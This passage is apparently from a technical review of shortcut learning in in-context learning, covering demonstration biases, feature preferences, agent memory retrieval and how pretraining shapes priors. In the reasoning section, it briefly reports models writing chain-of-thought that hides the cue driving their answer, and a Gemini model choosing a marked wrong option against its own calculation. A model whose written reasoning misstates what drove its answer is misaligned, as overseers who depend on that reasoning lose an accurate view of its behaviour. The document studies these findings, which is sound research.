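Adding demonstrations does not always reduce the effect of a shortcut. In Schoch and Ji's experiments, the length bias usually appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew as they added more, up to 32, but the damage from Tang and colleagues' trigger sentence shrank with more demonstrations. The two shortcuts probably differ because a model can detect an odd sentence in a single example but has to compare several to detect that one label goes with longer texts.

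Schoch and Ji also used prompts to correct a model that had learned a length bias in fine-tuning. Randomly chosen demonstrations counteracted the bias, but demonstrations with the opposite bias overcorrected it, and the model learned the reversed length rule instead.

### Step-by-step reasoning

If a model follows a shortcut because it answers too quickly, having it reason first might help. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight models, with and without demonstrations. Its tests, called Shortcut Suite, include the three kinds of HANS pairs. The shortcuts are in the test items, and the demonstrations are three random pairs from MNLI. The table shows accuracy on non-entailed pairs of the hardest kind, in which the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

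| Model | Zero-shot (%) | 3 demonstrations (%) | Zero-shot with reasoning (%) | 3 demonstrations with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.3 | 22.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 47.2 | 30.4 | 58.9 | 37.0 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 34.9 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |

Demonstrations made the problem much worse for three of the four models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models acquire biases from the examples. The demonstrations probably made the models more inclined to answer "entailment" in general. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the *entailed* pairs of this kind rose from 67.5% to 96.7%, so its average over entailed and non-entailed pairs hardly changed. The demonstrations are very unlikely to have taught the shared-words rule, because only about 2% of random three-pair prompts contain a pair to which that rule applies. Demonstrations can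 evidently make a model look more dependent on a shortcut even when they don't contain it.

Reasoning recovered some of this loss, but it wasn't reliably better than the plain zero-shot prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse with zero-shot reasoning than without it. Reasoning even lowered GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. Reasoning usually helps, as Yuan and colleagues say, especially when the prompt contains demonstrations, but these models' reasoning often led to the answer that the shortcut gives.

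Written reasoning in general can leave out the shortcut that led to an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which the correct option was in the same position, such as B, in every multiple-choice demonstration. When this pattern led a model to a wrong answer, the model still wrote a detailed argument for that answer and didn't mention the position.

Newer models trained to reason at length sometimes do mention such cues. In a common test, a black square marks the right option in every demonstration but may mark a wrong one in the final question. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used both this test and Hindsight Neglect, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) still uses the black squares. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025)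 quotes a Gemini model that worked out the right answer to the final question but wrote that "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct", it had to choose the marked option because the examples suggested that the user wanted this.

This model could do the intended task and had detected the shortcut, but it misinterpreted what the user was asking for. The demonstrations gave some grounds for the mistake, since ten marked answers in a row could well be an instruction. More reasoning won't necessarily correct this kind of error.

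Longer reasoning can also give distractions more influence. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) put misleading mathematical details into the questions themselves. Claude models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o-series models stayed highly accurate. Both groups are now well behind current models.

### Patterns in the amount of evidence

A model may also find a pattern in its prompt when nobody has planted one. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave people and nine models 39 statements about the members of two communities. Community A had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and community B had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds was the same. When asked to pick a teammate from one of the communities, people chose B 46% of the time, while the models chose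 it 15% of the time on average. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, chose it 12% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the models' preference for A, but it remained much stronger than people's.

Mai and colleagues treat any departure from an even split as a sign that the model sees a connection that isn't there. But there is a respectable reason to prefer A. A Bayesian learner who starts out thinking that every proportion of good deeds is equally likely would estimate the chance of a good deed as

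(good deeds + 1) / (all deeds + 2)

This gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for A and 10/15, or 66.7%, for B. If the learner has to choose, it should always choose A.

One of the control runs is harder to explain this way. Mai and colleagues changed A's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, which lowers its estimate to 65.4%. GPT-5.2 still chose B only 31% of the time and GPT-4o 22%. The difference between the communities is tiny, so choosing A would be a small mistake, and a learner with a stronger initial belief in even odds could still be justified in choosing it. When the communities had the same number of statements, most models split their choices fairly evenly, and they usually preferred the better community when the proportions differed. So the models can compare proportions, but the number of favourable statements also influences them. In a prompt with unequal numbers of examples per group,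 that number could act as a shortcut even if every example is accurate.

### Random examples and selected ones

Planted shortcuts can clearly mislead prompted models, yet the same kinds of model often showed small gaps on challenge sets. These results are compatible because the planted shortcuts were usually obvious and fit every demonstration, whereas random MNLI demonstrations rarely contain an example of the shared-words rule. Random selection can protect a model by keeping a shortcut out of the prompt, but the small gaps that result are not evidence that the model would avoid using a shortcut if the prompt contained one.

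Random selection protects against some shortcuts better than others. Few MNLI pairs share all their words, so word overlap is unlikely to match the labels by chance, but length can do so in any set of texts. In a prompt with four demonstrations, two per label, the two longest texts have the same label by chance in one prompt out of three. With eight demonstrations, four per label, the four longest all have the same label in only 1 prompt out of 35. Since Schoch and Ji's models generally needed about eight demonstrations to pick up a length bias, accidental length shortcuts are common mainly in prompts too small for models to learn them from. Models could pick up a more conspicuous feature, such as an unusual style, even from a small prompt.

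People often don't choose the examples in their prompts at random, and neither do some automated systems. An agent uses a language model to take a series of actions, such as finding and heating food in a simulated house. Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and add those most similar to the current task to the prompt, where they work much like demonstrations. Because these records resemble each other and the current task, they are more likely than random examples to share an accidental feature.

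*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four such memory systems. In one of its examples, when a task involves heating something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, whatever the task requires.

In the simulated house, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed 51.9% of ordinary tasks without memory and 76.3% with the memory system A-Mem. Other tasks were designed to trigger spurious patterns, and the records omitted the common cause behind each pattern. On these tasks, the share of the model's reasoning that relied on such a pattern rose from 7.3% without memory to 61.8% with A-Mem. Some increase was inevitable, because an agent without memory has no records to mislead it. But retrieval produced both the benefit and the harm,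 so retrieving fewer records would reduce both.

The researchers instead changed how the system represents and ranks its records. For each new record, their method subtracts the average of the records from the same step of the task, which removes much of what they share only because of the situation. When the agent retrieves records, the method ranks lower any whose relevance seems to depend on this shared context. With a Llama 4 model and a memory system called AriGraph, this raised accuracy on ordinary tasks in the simulated house from 71.6% to 83.2% and lowered reliance on the same kind of pattern from 61.8% to 42.5%. The remaining errors can build up, because the agent stores its own actions as records and may later retrieve them as examples.

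## Which feature a model prefers when the examples fit two rules

One-sided HANS demonstrations badly misled GPT-4 only on a sentence type where it already tended to give the planted answer. Si and colleagues (2023) measured such tendencies directly by giving models underspecified demonstrations and testing them on items where the two possible rules give different answers.

### Measuring feature bias

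Two features, h₁ and h₂, each have the value 0 or 1 for any text. In the example of film and restaurant reviews, h₁ is sentiment (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and h₂ is topic (1 for films, 0 for restaurants). The two features agree in every demonstration, and the label is their shared value. They disagree in every test item.

| Review | Sentiment (h₁) | Topic (h₂) | Used as |
|---|---|---|---|
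| Positive, of a film | 1 | 1 | Demonstration, label 1 |
| Negative, of a restaurant | 0 | 0 | Demonstration, label 0 |
| Positive, of a restaurant | 1 | 0 | Test item |
| Negative, of a film | 0 | 1 | Test item |

If f(x) is the model's answer for a test item x, the *h-accuracy* for a feature h is

h-accuracy = (number of test items where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test items)

Every answer matches exactly one of the two features, so h₁-accuracy and h₂-accuracy add up to 100%. The difference between them measures the feature bias. A model that follows sentiment on 92.4% of the test reviews follows topic on the other 7.6%, a bias of 84.8 percentage points.

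A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The model may have no preference, but it may also be guessing, or giving the same answer every time, which scores 50% because each feature has as many 0s as 1s in the test set. The score also depends on the model's ability as well as its preference. A model that always tries to judge entailment but gets 20% of the pairs wrong will seem to follow the other feature on those pairs.

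### What two GPT-3 models preferred

Si and colleagues gave each model 16 demonstrations in random order, eight per label. The labels were just "1" and "0", and the prompt included no instruction. They tested on 1,200 items and averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations. The models were davinci, the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, a later instruction-tuned version. The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended feature, which is the one the dataset is normally used to predict.

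| Intended feature | Competing feature | davinci (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment | Shared words | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment | Length of the hypothesis | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Entailment | Negation in the hypothesis | 58.1 | 65.3 |
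| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Shared words | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |

Both models almost always followed sentiment when the alternative was length or punctuation. Length did influence the models that Schoch and Ji tested on HANS and PAWS, but the intended feature in those tests is harder to judge than the sentiment of a review. On comments that were either toxic or harmless, neither model had a clear overall preference between toxicity and the competing features, such as which group a comment mentions.

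On inference and question answering, the base model mostly preferred the competing feature. When entailment and shared words disagreed, it followed shared words 69.5% of the time. Premise 4 of the argument for prompting (that the prior does not favour the shortcut) is therefore false for this model when the shortcut is shared words, the best-known one in the field. The model's strongest preference was for genre, such as whether a pair came from a government document or from fiction. Genre is a shortcut if the task is inference, but it is also a sensible way to sort texts.

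However, the base model may have been unable to judge entailment. Smaller models often do no better than chance at inference, and a model that can't judge entailment will follow any other feature it can detect. Even when half of the demonstrations showed that entailment was the rule, davinci scored only 54.9% on examples where entailment and shared words pointed to different answers.

The instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, preferred the intended feature in every row. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. But the two models also differ in their pretraining data. According to Mueller and colleagues, text-davinci-002 is a tuned version of code-davinci-002, a model pretrained on a lot of code. The preference was also sometimes weak. Where entailment and shared words disagree, text-davinci-002 gave the shared-words answer for 39% of the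 pairs.

### Grammar, position and simplicity

A score of 50% is less ambiguous when the model writes a sentence than when it chooses between two labels. Mueller and colleagues used eight demonstrations that turn a statement into a question. In one, "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes a question that begins with "Have". The intended rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, but the demonstrations also fit a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

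The two rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The intended rule moves "haven't", while the positional rule moves "have" and produces an ungrammatical sentence. A model that consistently uses the positional rule scores 0% on such sentences, which distinguishes it from a model that is guessing.

Most of the models learned to transform the ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the harder ones varied widely. Size didn't explain the differences, since Llama 2 did better than PaLM, which has almost eight times as many weights. The model text-davinci-003, which was further trained with reinforcement learning on people's ratings, did at least as well as other GPT-3.5 models on ordinary sentences but consistently worse than text-davinci-002 on the harder ones. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary, but it is a reason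 not to assume that later training always moves a model's preferences towards the intended feature.

Perhaps models prefer the simpler rule. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted two rules. The simple rule copies the first digit, and the complex one takes the majority of three other digits. On strings where the two rules give different labels, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule.

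A Bayesian learner would do the same, because a family of complicated rules usually has more members, so each gets a smaller share of the prior. With seven digits, there are 7 ways to copy one digit and 35 ways to take the majority of three. If the two families are equally likely at the start, each copying rule is five times as likely as each majority rule.

Deora and colleagues also report that GPT-4 switched to the complex rule, the majority rule, when the examples required it. But as they describe the test, every label in those prompts was the opposite of what the simple rule predicts. "Reverse the first digit" therefore fits all the examples and gives the same answer to the test question as the majority rule, so GPT-4 may never have used the majority rule.

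Simplicity explains the results on film reviews only if it is defined relative to the model. Checking for an exclamation mark takes one line of code and judging sentiment takes far more, yet both GPT-3 models overwhelmingly relied on sentiment. Pretraining has evidently made sentiment easy for them to use.

### Changing the preference through the prompt

Si and colleagues tried four ways to make a model use a chosen feature. They replaced "1" and "0" with meaningful *label words*, such as "positive" and "negative". They added an *instruction* that described the rule. They added an *explanation* to each demonstration, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. They also replaced half of the demonstrations with *disambiguating examples*, on which the two features disagree and the label follows the chosen one.

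The first row of the table gives the average accuracy for the chosen feature with the original prompt. The other rows give the change in percentage points. "Intended" means the researchers steered the model towards the dataset's usual task, and "competing" means they steered it towards the other feature. The "intended" columns leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

| Prompt | davinci, intended | text-davinci-002, intended | davinci, competing | text-davinci-002, competing |
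|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (%) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions made little difference to the base model but worked fairly well on the instruction-tuned one. More surprisingly, examples that show which rule applies often worked no better than label words or explanations, which add no new examples. There were also very large differences between features that don't show up in the averages, as in these results for text-davinci-002. Each row gives the share of answers that followed the feature named first.

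| Chosen feature (and its competitor) | Original (%) | Disambiguating examples (%) | Label words (%) | Instruction (%) | Explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant (sentiment) | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Final punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |
| Shared words (entailment) | 39.2 | 51.9 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 |

Eight disambiguating examples reversed the model's preference for sentiment over topic but barely affected its preference for sentiment over punctuation. If each rule has a 10% error rate, as in the earlier Bayesian example, eight examples multiply the odds for the rule they support by 9^8, or about 43 million. Evidence that strong should reverse the preference, as it did for topic. For punctuation, either the prior favoured sentiment implausibly strongly or, more likely, the model hardly treated punctuation as a possible rule.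 Si and colleagues similarly suspect that features such as word overlap are hard for models to recognise.

Avoiding the shared-words shortcut requires the opposite change, towards entailment. Disambiguating examples raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on entailment from 60.8% to 73.1%, and an instruction raised it to 70.9%, but with either one the model still gave the shared-words answer for more than a quarter of the pairs. The base model's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 54.9% with disambiguating examples, but only to 37.9% with an instruction.

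Newer models also do better when the demonstrations fit only one rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares such demonstrations with ambiguous ones in models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Both models were more accurate with the unambiguous demonstrations, whether given two, four or eight, and the advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

### The cost of a strong preference

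Instruction tuning seems to make some preferences harder to change. When disambiguating examples favoured a feature other than sentiment, such as length or capital letters, the base model followed that feature 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 39.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

Experiments with flipped labels give similar results. In these prompts, positive reviews might be labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", so the model has to go against the labels' usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, even though it included no flipped labels.

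Kossen and colleagues, who had found that performance with flipped labels levels off, also tried arbitrary replacement labels. Models learned these more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones. That ordering makes sense if the prior helps models learn the usual labels, has little effect on arbitrary ones and hinders learning flipped ones.

Fine-tuning can overcome such a prior more easily than prompting can. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially on prompts that contained demonstrations. But fine-tuning can also replace a correct preference with a shortcut if the training data support the shortcut.

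Models can also learn to resolve ambiguity in general. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on short sentences with two features, such as "The researcher is in the museum", which mentions a person and an indoor place. One of the features determined whether the label was X or Y. With one example per label and an instruction that withheld the category, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected when the examples fit both rules. The exception was negation, which people identified as the relevant feature every time, so people have feature biases too.

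When the instruction named the feature, people were almost always right, and text-davinci-003 came close. The researchers also gave people and models up to 20 examples without naming the feature. If the two features vary independently, the chance that n examples still fit both is

2 × (1/2)^n

because the second feature can match the labels either directly or in reverse. That is 1 in 8 after four examples and about 1 in 524,000 after twenty. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people. All the models did worse than an ideal learner, which finds the rule as soon as the examples determine it.

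Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts in which later examples resolved an ambiguity between two features. The fine-tuned model did about as well as text-davinci-002 on tasks with features absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. Improvement evidently requires training on prompts where two features are plausible.

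### Two numbers and a line

Models bring many associations from pretraining to reviews and sentence pairs, which makes it hard to tell what a learning method contributes. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler task. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the answer is one of two nonsense words, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, a straight line separates the two labels.

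The researchers varied the angle of this line. At 0° the line is horizontal, so only the second number affects the label, and at 90° only the first does. At 45° the label depends on which number is larger. An ideal learner with no preference among angles should find these tasks about equally difficult.

The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. For each number of examples, up to 200 per label, the researchers either put the examples in the prompt or fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the same examples in the same order. They then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs.

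In-context learning and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at a similar speed, and both got nearly all the training examples right. Overall accuracy would therefore have shown almost no difference between them, although the fine-tuned model was more confident. Maps of the model's answers across the whole grid showed two tendencies, both stronger with in-context learning.

The first habit was to label pairs according to numbers that had already appeared. If the prompt contained an example with 37 as its first number, the model tended to give the same label to other pairs starting with 37. This produced stripes along the rows and columns of the grid, especially when there were few examples. The second habit was a tendency to divide the grid along the diagonal, as if the question were "which number is larger?"

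With these habits, the prompted model should do best at 0°, 45° and 90°, and it did, over 20 sets of examples per angle. A line fitted to its answers was too steep for tasks at 30° and too shallow for tasks at 60°, so both errors were towards 45°. The fine-tuned model also did better at 0°, 45° and 90°, but its answers were less biased towards the diagonal.

Labelling points by which number is larger is a very good shortcut for a line at 30°. If that line and the diagonal both pass through the middle of the grid, the two rules disagree on only about 11% of points, such as (80, 75). A prompt with 200 random examples per label therefore contains about 42 counterexamples to the shortcut. The model's accuracy improved, so it did use this evidence, but its bias towards the diagonal was still detectable.

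The habits also appeared, more weakly, when Confavreux and colleagues replaced the numbers with adjectives ordered from "Abysmal" to "Amazing", so the numbers are not their only source. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models had similar habits on the number task, although several newer and larger models learned the task less well than Llama 3. In a harder version with two crossing lines, learning was slower and the angle mattered less.

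Tests of such preferences can mislead. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of curve best explained models' numerical predictions. The test favored rough, jagged curves, but it did so even for predictions from a statistical method that assumes smooth curves, because the model of jagged curves allows a wider range of predictions. After a correction for this bias, smooth curves sometimes fitted the language models' predictions better. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on smooth functions also moved the models' predictions toward smooth curves.

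How much prompting and fine-tuning differ may depend on how well the model has learned the task. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, prompted and fine-tuned models ranked strings similarly when both had only partly learned the language, but their rankings diverged as they improved. The choice of symbols also affected the prompted models but not the fine-tuned ones. Since the symbols carry no information about the grammar, this is another sign that prompting preserves more of pretraining's influence than fine-tuning does.

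### When the labels alternate

Confavreux and colleagues also found that a regular order of examples could make the prompted model fail completely. When the prompt contained equal numbers of each label in strict alternation (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud), the model gave the first label to every test pair, even pairs that the prompt had listed with the second label.

The alternating pattern is a second rule that fits every demonstration, because "Baz" follows "Rud" whatever the numbers are. So the model had continued the sequence correctly and ignored the classification task. Since its answer never changed, its accuracy fell to about 50%. Longer repeating patterns, such as one with a period of eight, had little or no effect compared with random order.

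This shortcut resembles the planted triggers of the previous experiments, but someone could easily create it while trying to write a fair prompt, because alternating the labels is a natural way to balance them. In a random order, the labels of 16 balanced demonstrations strictly alternate in only one prompt out of 6,435. With four balanced demonstrations, they do so in one out of three.

### Inside the model

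The model's activations, the values its layers compute while processing an input, also differed between the two methods. Confavreux and colleagues recorded the activations for every pair of numbers and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The prompted and fine-tuned models were similar in their early layers. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. The prompted model kept more varied activations that still depended on the particular numbers. It also represented pairs from its prompt as unusually similar to each other, whatever their labels. Fine-tuning only small added components reduced the collapse, but freezing the model's output layer did not remove it.

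Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With five demonstrations, activations in the early layers of Llama 3 formed groups that closely matched the subjects. The score was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with less than 0.27 without demonstrations. Fine-tuning instead produced clearer groups by answer letter (A to D) in the later layers. Part of the grouping by subject may come from the prompts, since questions on the same subject apparently used the same five demonstrations.

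Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize worse, but they stress that their evidence is only a correlation. This evidence doesn't establish that fine-tuning discards the information a model would need to avoid a shortcut. Grouping by label doesn't reveal which feature produced the label, since a network that had learned the shape of stars and moons could separate its activations into two groups just as cleanly as one that had learned their position. A model also doesn't necessarily use all the information it keeps, and whether it takes a shortcut depends on which information determines its answer.

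### The same preference on two tasks

On the number task, the model prefers the diagonal whether the line is at 45° or 30°. This preference helps at 45°, but at 30° it hurts and is an inherited shortcut. Someone who tested only the 45° line could therefore conclude that in-context learning finds the intended rule from very few examples, while someone who tested only the 30° line could conclude that it takes shortcuts.

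For the reviews, the two h-accuracies always add up to 100%, so every point a stronger prior gains for a user who wants sentiment is lost for a user who gives the same prompt but wants topic.

Entailment can also be a shortcut. In one of their instructions, Si and colleagues told the model to check whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, which made shared words the intended feature. Text-davinci-002 followed that feature on only 35.4% of the test pairs and gave the entailment answer on the rest. Its preference for entailment, which would make it look robust on HANS, caused it to fail a task that a short program can do perfectly.

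A good score on HANS therefore can't show whether a prompted model learned the intended rule from its demonstrations or preferred it from the start. Reversing the task can help separate these explanations if the model can detect both features. A model that learns from demonstrations should change its answers when new demonstrations support the other feature. By this test, text-davinci-002 learned readily when choosing between sentiment and topic, but hardly at all when choosing between sentiment and punctuation.

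## How pretraining creates the preferences that prompting reveals

The original GPT-3 preferred to classify by shared words rather than by entailment, so premise 4 is false for the best-known shortcut. Si and colleagues' tests can't show where that preference came from. Pretraining is the likely source, because it is the only training a base model has had (instruction tuning can then change the preference, as it may have in text-davinci-002). But to show that a property of the pretraining data causes a preference, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, which is very expensive for a large model. Most evidence from ordinary language models is therefore correlational, and most causal evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch.

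### Familiar statements

A prompted model may accept a conclusion because it is familiar, regardless of the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues tested this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), using LLaMA with 65 billion weights, PaLM with 540 billion, and text-davinci-003. Each prompt had four demonstrations with explanations. Each test pair consisted of two short statements about the same two things, such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice", so entailment depended only on the verb phrases.

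They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it the premise. Then they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The new premises rarely entailed their hypotheses (a manual check found accidental entailments in 9.6% of the new pairs). But the models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they considered the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for text-davinci-003).

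The next table uses the original premises and separates pairs where the rule "answer entailment if the hypothesis is familiar" gives the right answer from pairs where it gives the wrong one. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names.

| Model | Familiarity right | Familiarity wrong | Familiarity right, no names | Familiarity wrong, no names |
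|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Removing the names narrowed the difference for all three models, so names seem to trigger the memory. Replacing them with other real names also had a large effect, although it doesn't change the logic. Text-davinci-003 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones.

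The demonstrations made clear what kind of answer was wanted, and McKenna and colleagues report that telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference. This weakens the objection that the models were being reasonable. The objection is that someone who knows that Bush is a Texan politician might well say yes when asked whether it's true, without considering what follows from the premise.

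They also found a shortcut based on how common the verb phrases are. Specific terms often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run", and they tend to be rarer. A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the premise uses the rarer phrase. With random premises and no names, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise's phrase was the rarer one. This correlation exists throughout the language, so it is the kind of exception Brown and colleagues had in mind when they recommended zero-shot prompts.

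These experiments show that changing the names or the premise changes the answers. The evidence for a link to pretraining is less direct, because the researchers used each model's own answers to infer what it had memorised, and Google's counts of words in books to estimate how common phrases are. LLaMA and PaLM had no instruction tuning, so the bias must come from pretraining, but nobody varied the pretraining data to find which property caused it.

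*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a simple account: a model's prior for each candidate answer follows that answer's frequency in the pretraining text. If the model has read the wrong pairing 100 times as often as the right one, its prior odds are 100 to 1 against the right answer, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

### The topic of the demonstrations

A model's existing associations with the demonstrations can also affect its answers. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang et al., 2024) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on sorting news articles into four categories. Four prompts had the same labels in the same order, with each label appearing equally often, but the articles in each prompt leaned towards a different topic. This was possible because many articles fit more than one category. For instance, an article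 about Manchester United's television revenue concerns both sport and business. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave each label on 100 test articles, 25 per category.

| Topic the demonstrations lean towards | World | Sports | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sports | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Business | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
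| Technology | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Each label was most probable under the prompt that leaned towards its topic, where its probability was 5 to 9 percentage points higher than its average under the other three prompts. Label counts and label order can't explain this, since they were the same in all four prompts. The effect is modest and was measured with only one prompt per topic.

Jang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the meanings they learned in pretraining instead of learning how the demonstrations map texts to labels. Their remedy estimates this bias and divides it out:

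adjusted score of a label = P(label | test text, demonstrations) / average of P(label | one demonstration's text, the other demonstrations)

The average covers all demonstrations, and half of it comes from versions with the words in random order. Across 27 datasets, the adjustment raised GPT-J's average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60. It also raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49 when arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, so that the model had to learn a new mapping.

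The improvement isn't good evidence that the model learned the mapping any better. For a given prompt, the denominator is the same for every test text. With two labels, dividing by it moves the cut-off between them but doesn't change which texts the model rates as more likely to be positive. The adjustment therefore corrects a general lean towards some labels. Part of that lean may have nothing to do with meaning, since the gain was almost as large with arbitrary numbers. Here too, the role of pretraining is an inference, because Jang and colleagues varied only the prompts.

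### Patterns made of rare tokens

Pretraining also affects how well a model can follow a pattern it can't have memorised. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) followed by an eleventh, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again. The model should continue with the eleventh. When the tokens were common whole words, every model with at least 410 million weights gave the right token more than 98% of the time.

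Accuracy was lower with rarer tokens. The researchers measured rarity by a token's position in the model's vocabulary list, which roughly follows frequency because the procedure that builds the list adds common sequences first. The correlation between position and accuracy was about −0.7. Saved copies of the 12-billion-parameter model from early in pretraining show that it learned to copy common tokens first. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed but never disappeared.

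This evidence is correlational, and frequency can't be the whole explanation. The common whole words did better than tokens from every part of the vocabulary list, including the part with the most frequent tokens, so being a whole word probably helps too.

The result is compatible with McKenna and colleagues' finding that common names made inference worse. Familiarity can help a model copy a token, because copying only requires recognising it. Judging a new statement about India requires the model to set aside what it has read about India, so familiarity can make that harder.

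### Rules and examples

Researchers who train a network from scratch can control what it brings to the prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, did this with artificial items that have two features. Think of them as colour and shape, with "dax" and "wug" as labels:

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Red circle | dax |
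| Red square | dax |
| Blue square | wug |
| Blue circle | ? |

Colour alone explains the labels, so a learner that uses the simplest rule labels the blue circle "wug". A learner that compares the blue circle with whole examples has no clear answer, because it matches one "dax" in shape and the "wug" in colour. Shape is a weak shortcut here, since the only circle among the examples is a "dax".

When the labels stayed the same throughout training, the network could store them in its weights, and it always followed the rule. To test learning from context, the researchers first trained a network on sequences in which the labels kept changing, so it had to look them up in the examples. Both strategies worked equally well on those sequences. Given the examples above in its context, this network chose each label about half the time. In-context learning was therefore more susceptible to the shortcut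 than learning in the weights, the opposite of what the argument for prompting would suggest. Confavreux and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3, which labelled pairs of numbers by the numbers they shared with examples.

Chan and colleagues then trained a network on sequences that could be solved only with the rule, and the network also followed the rule when it learned from context. Because changing the training data changed how the network generalized, this is causal evidence that pretraining can determine how a network generalizes from its prompt.

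They also tested ordinary language models on colour and shape words. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion followed it less, and one with 1 billion hardly followed it. The researchers suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns, which only large models pick up. This part of the evidence is correlational, and making the small networks larger did not have the same effect.

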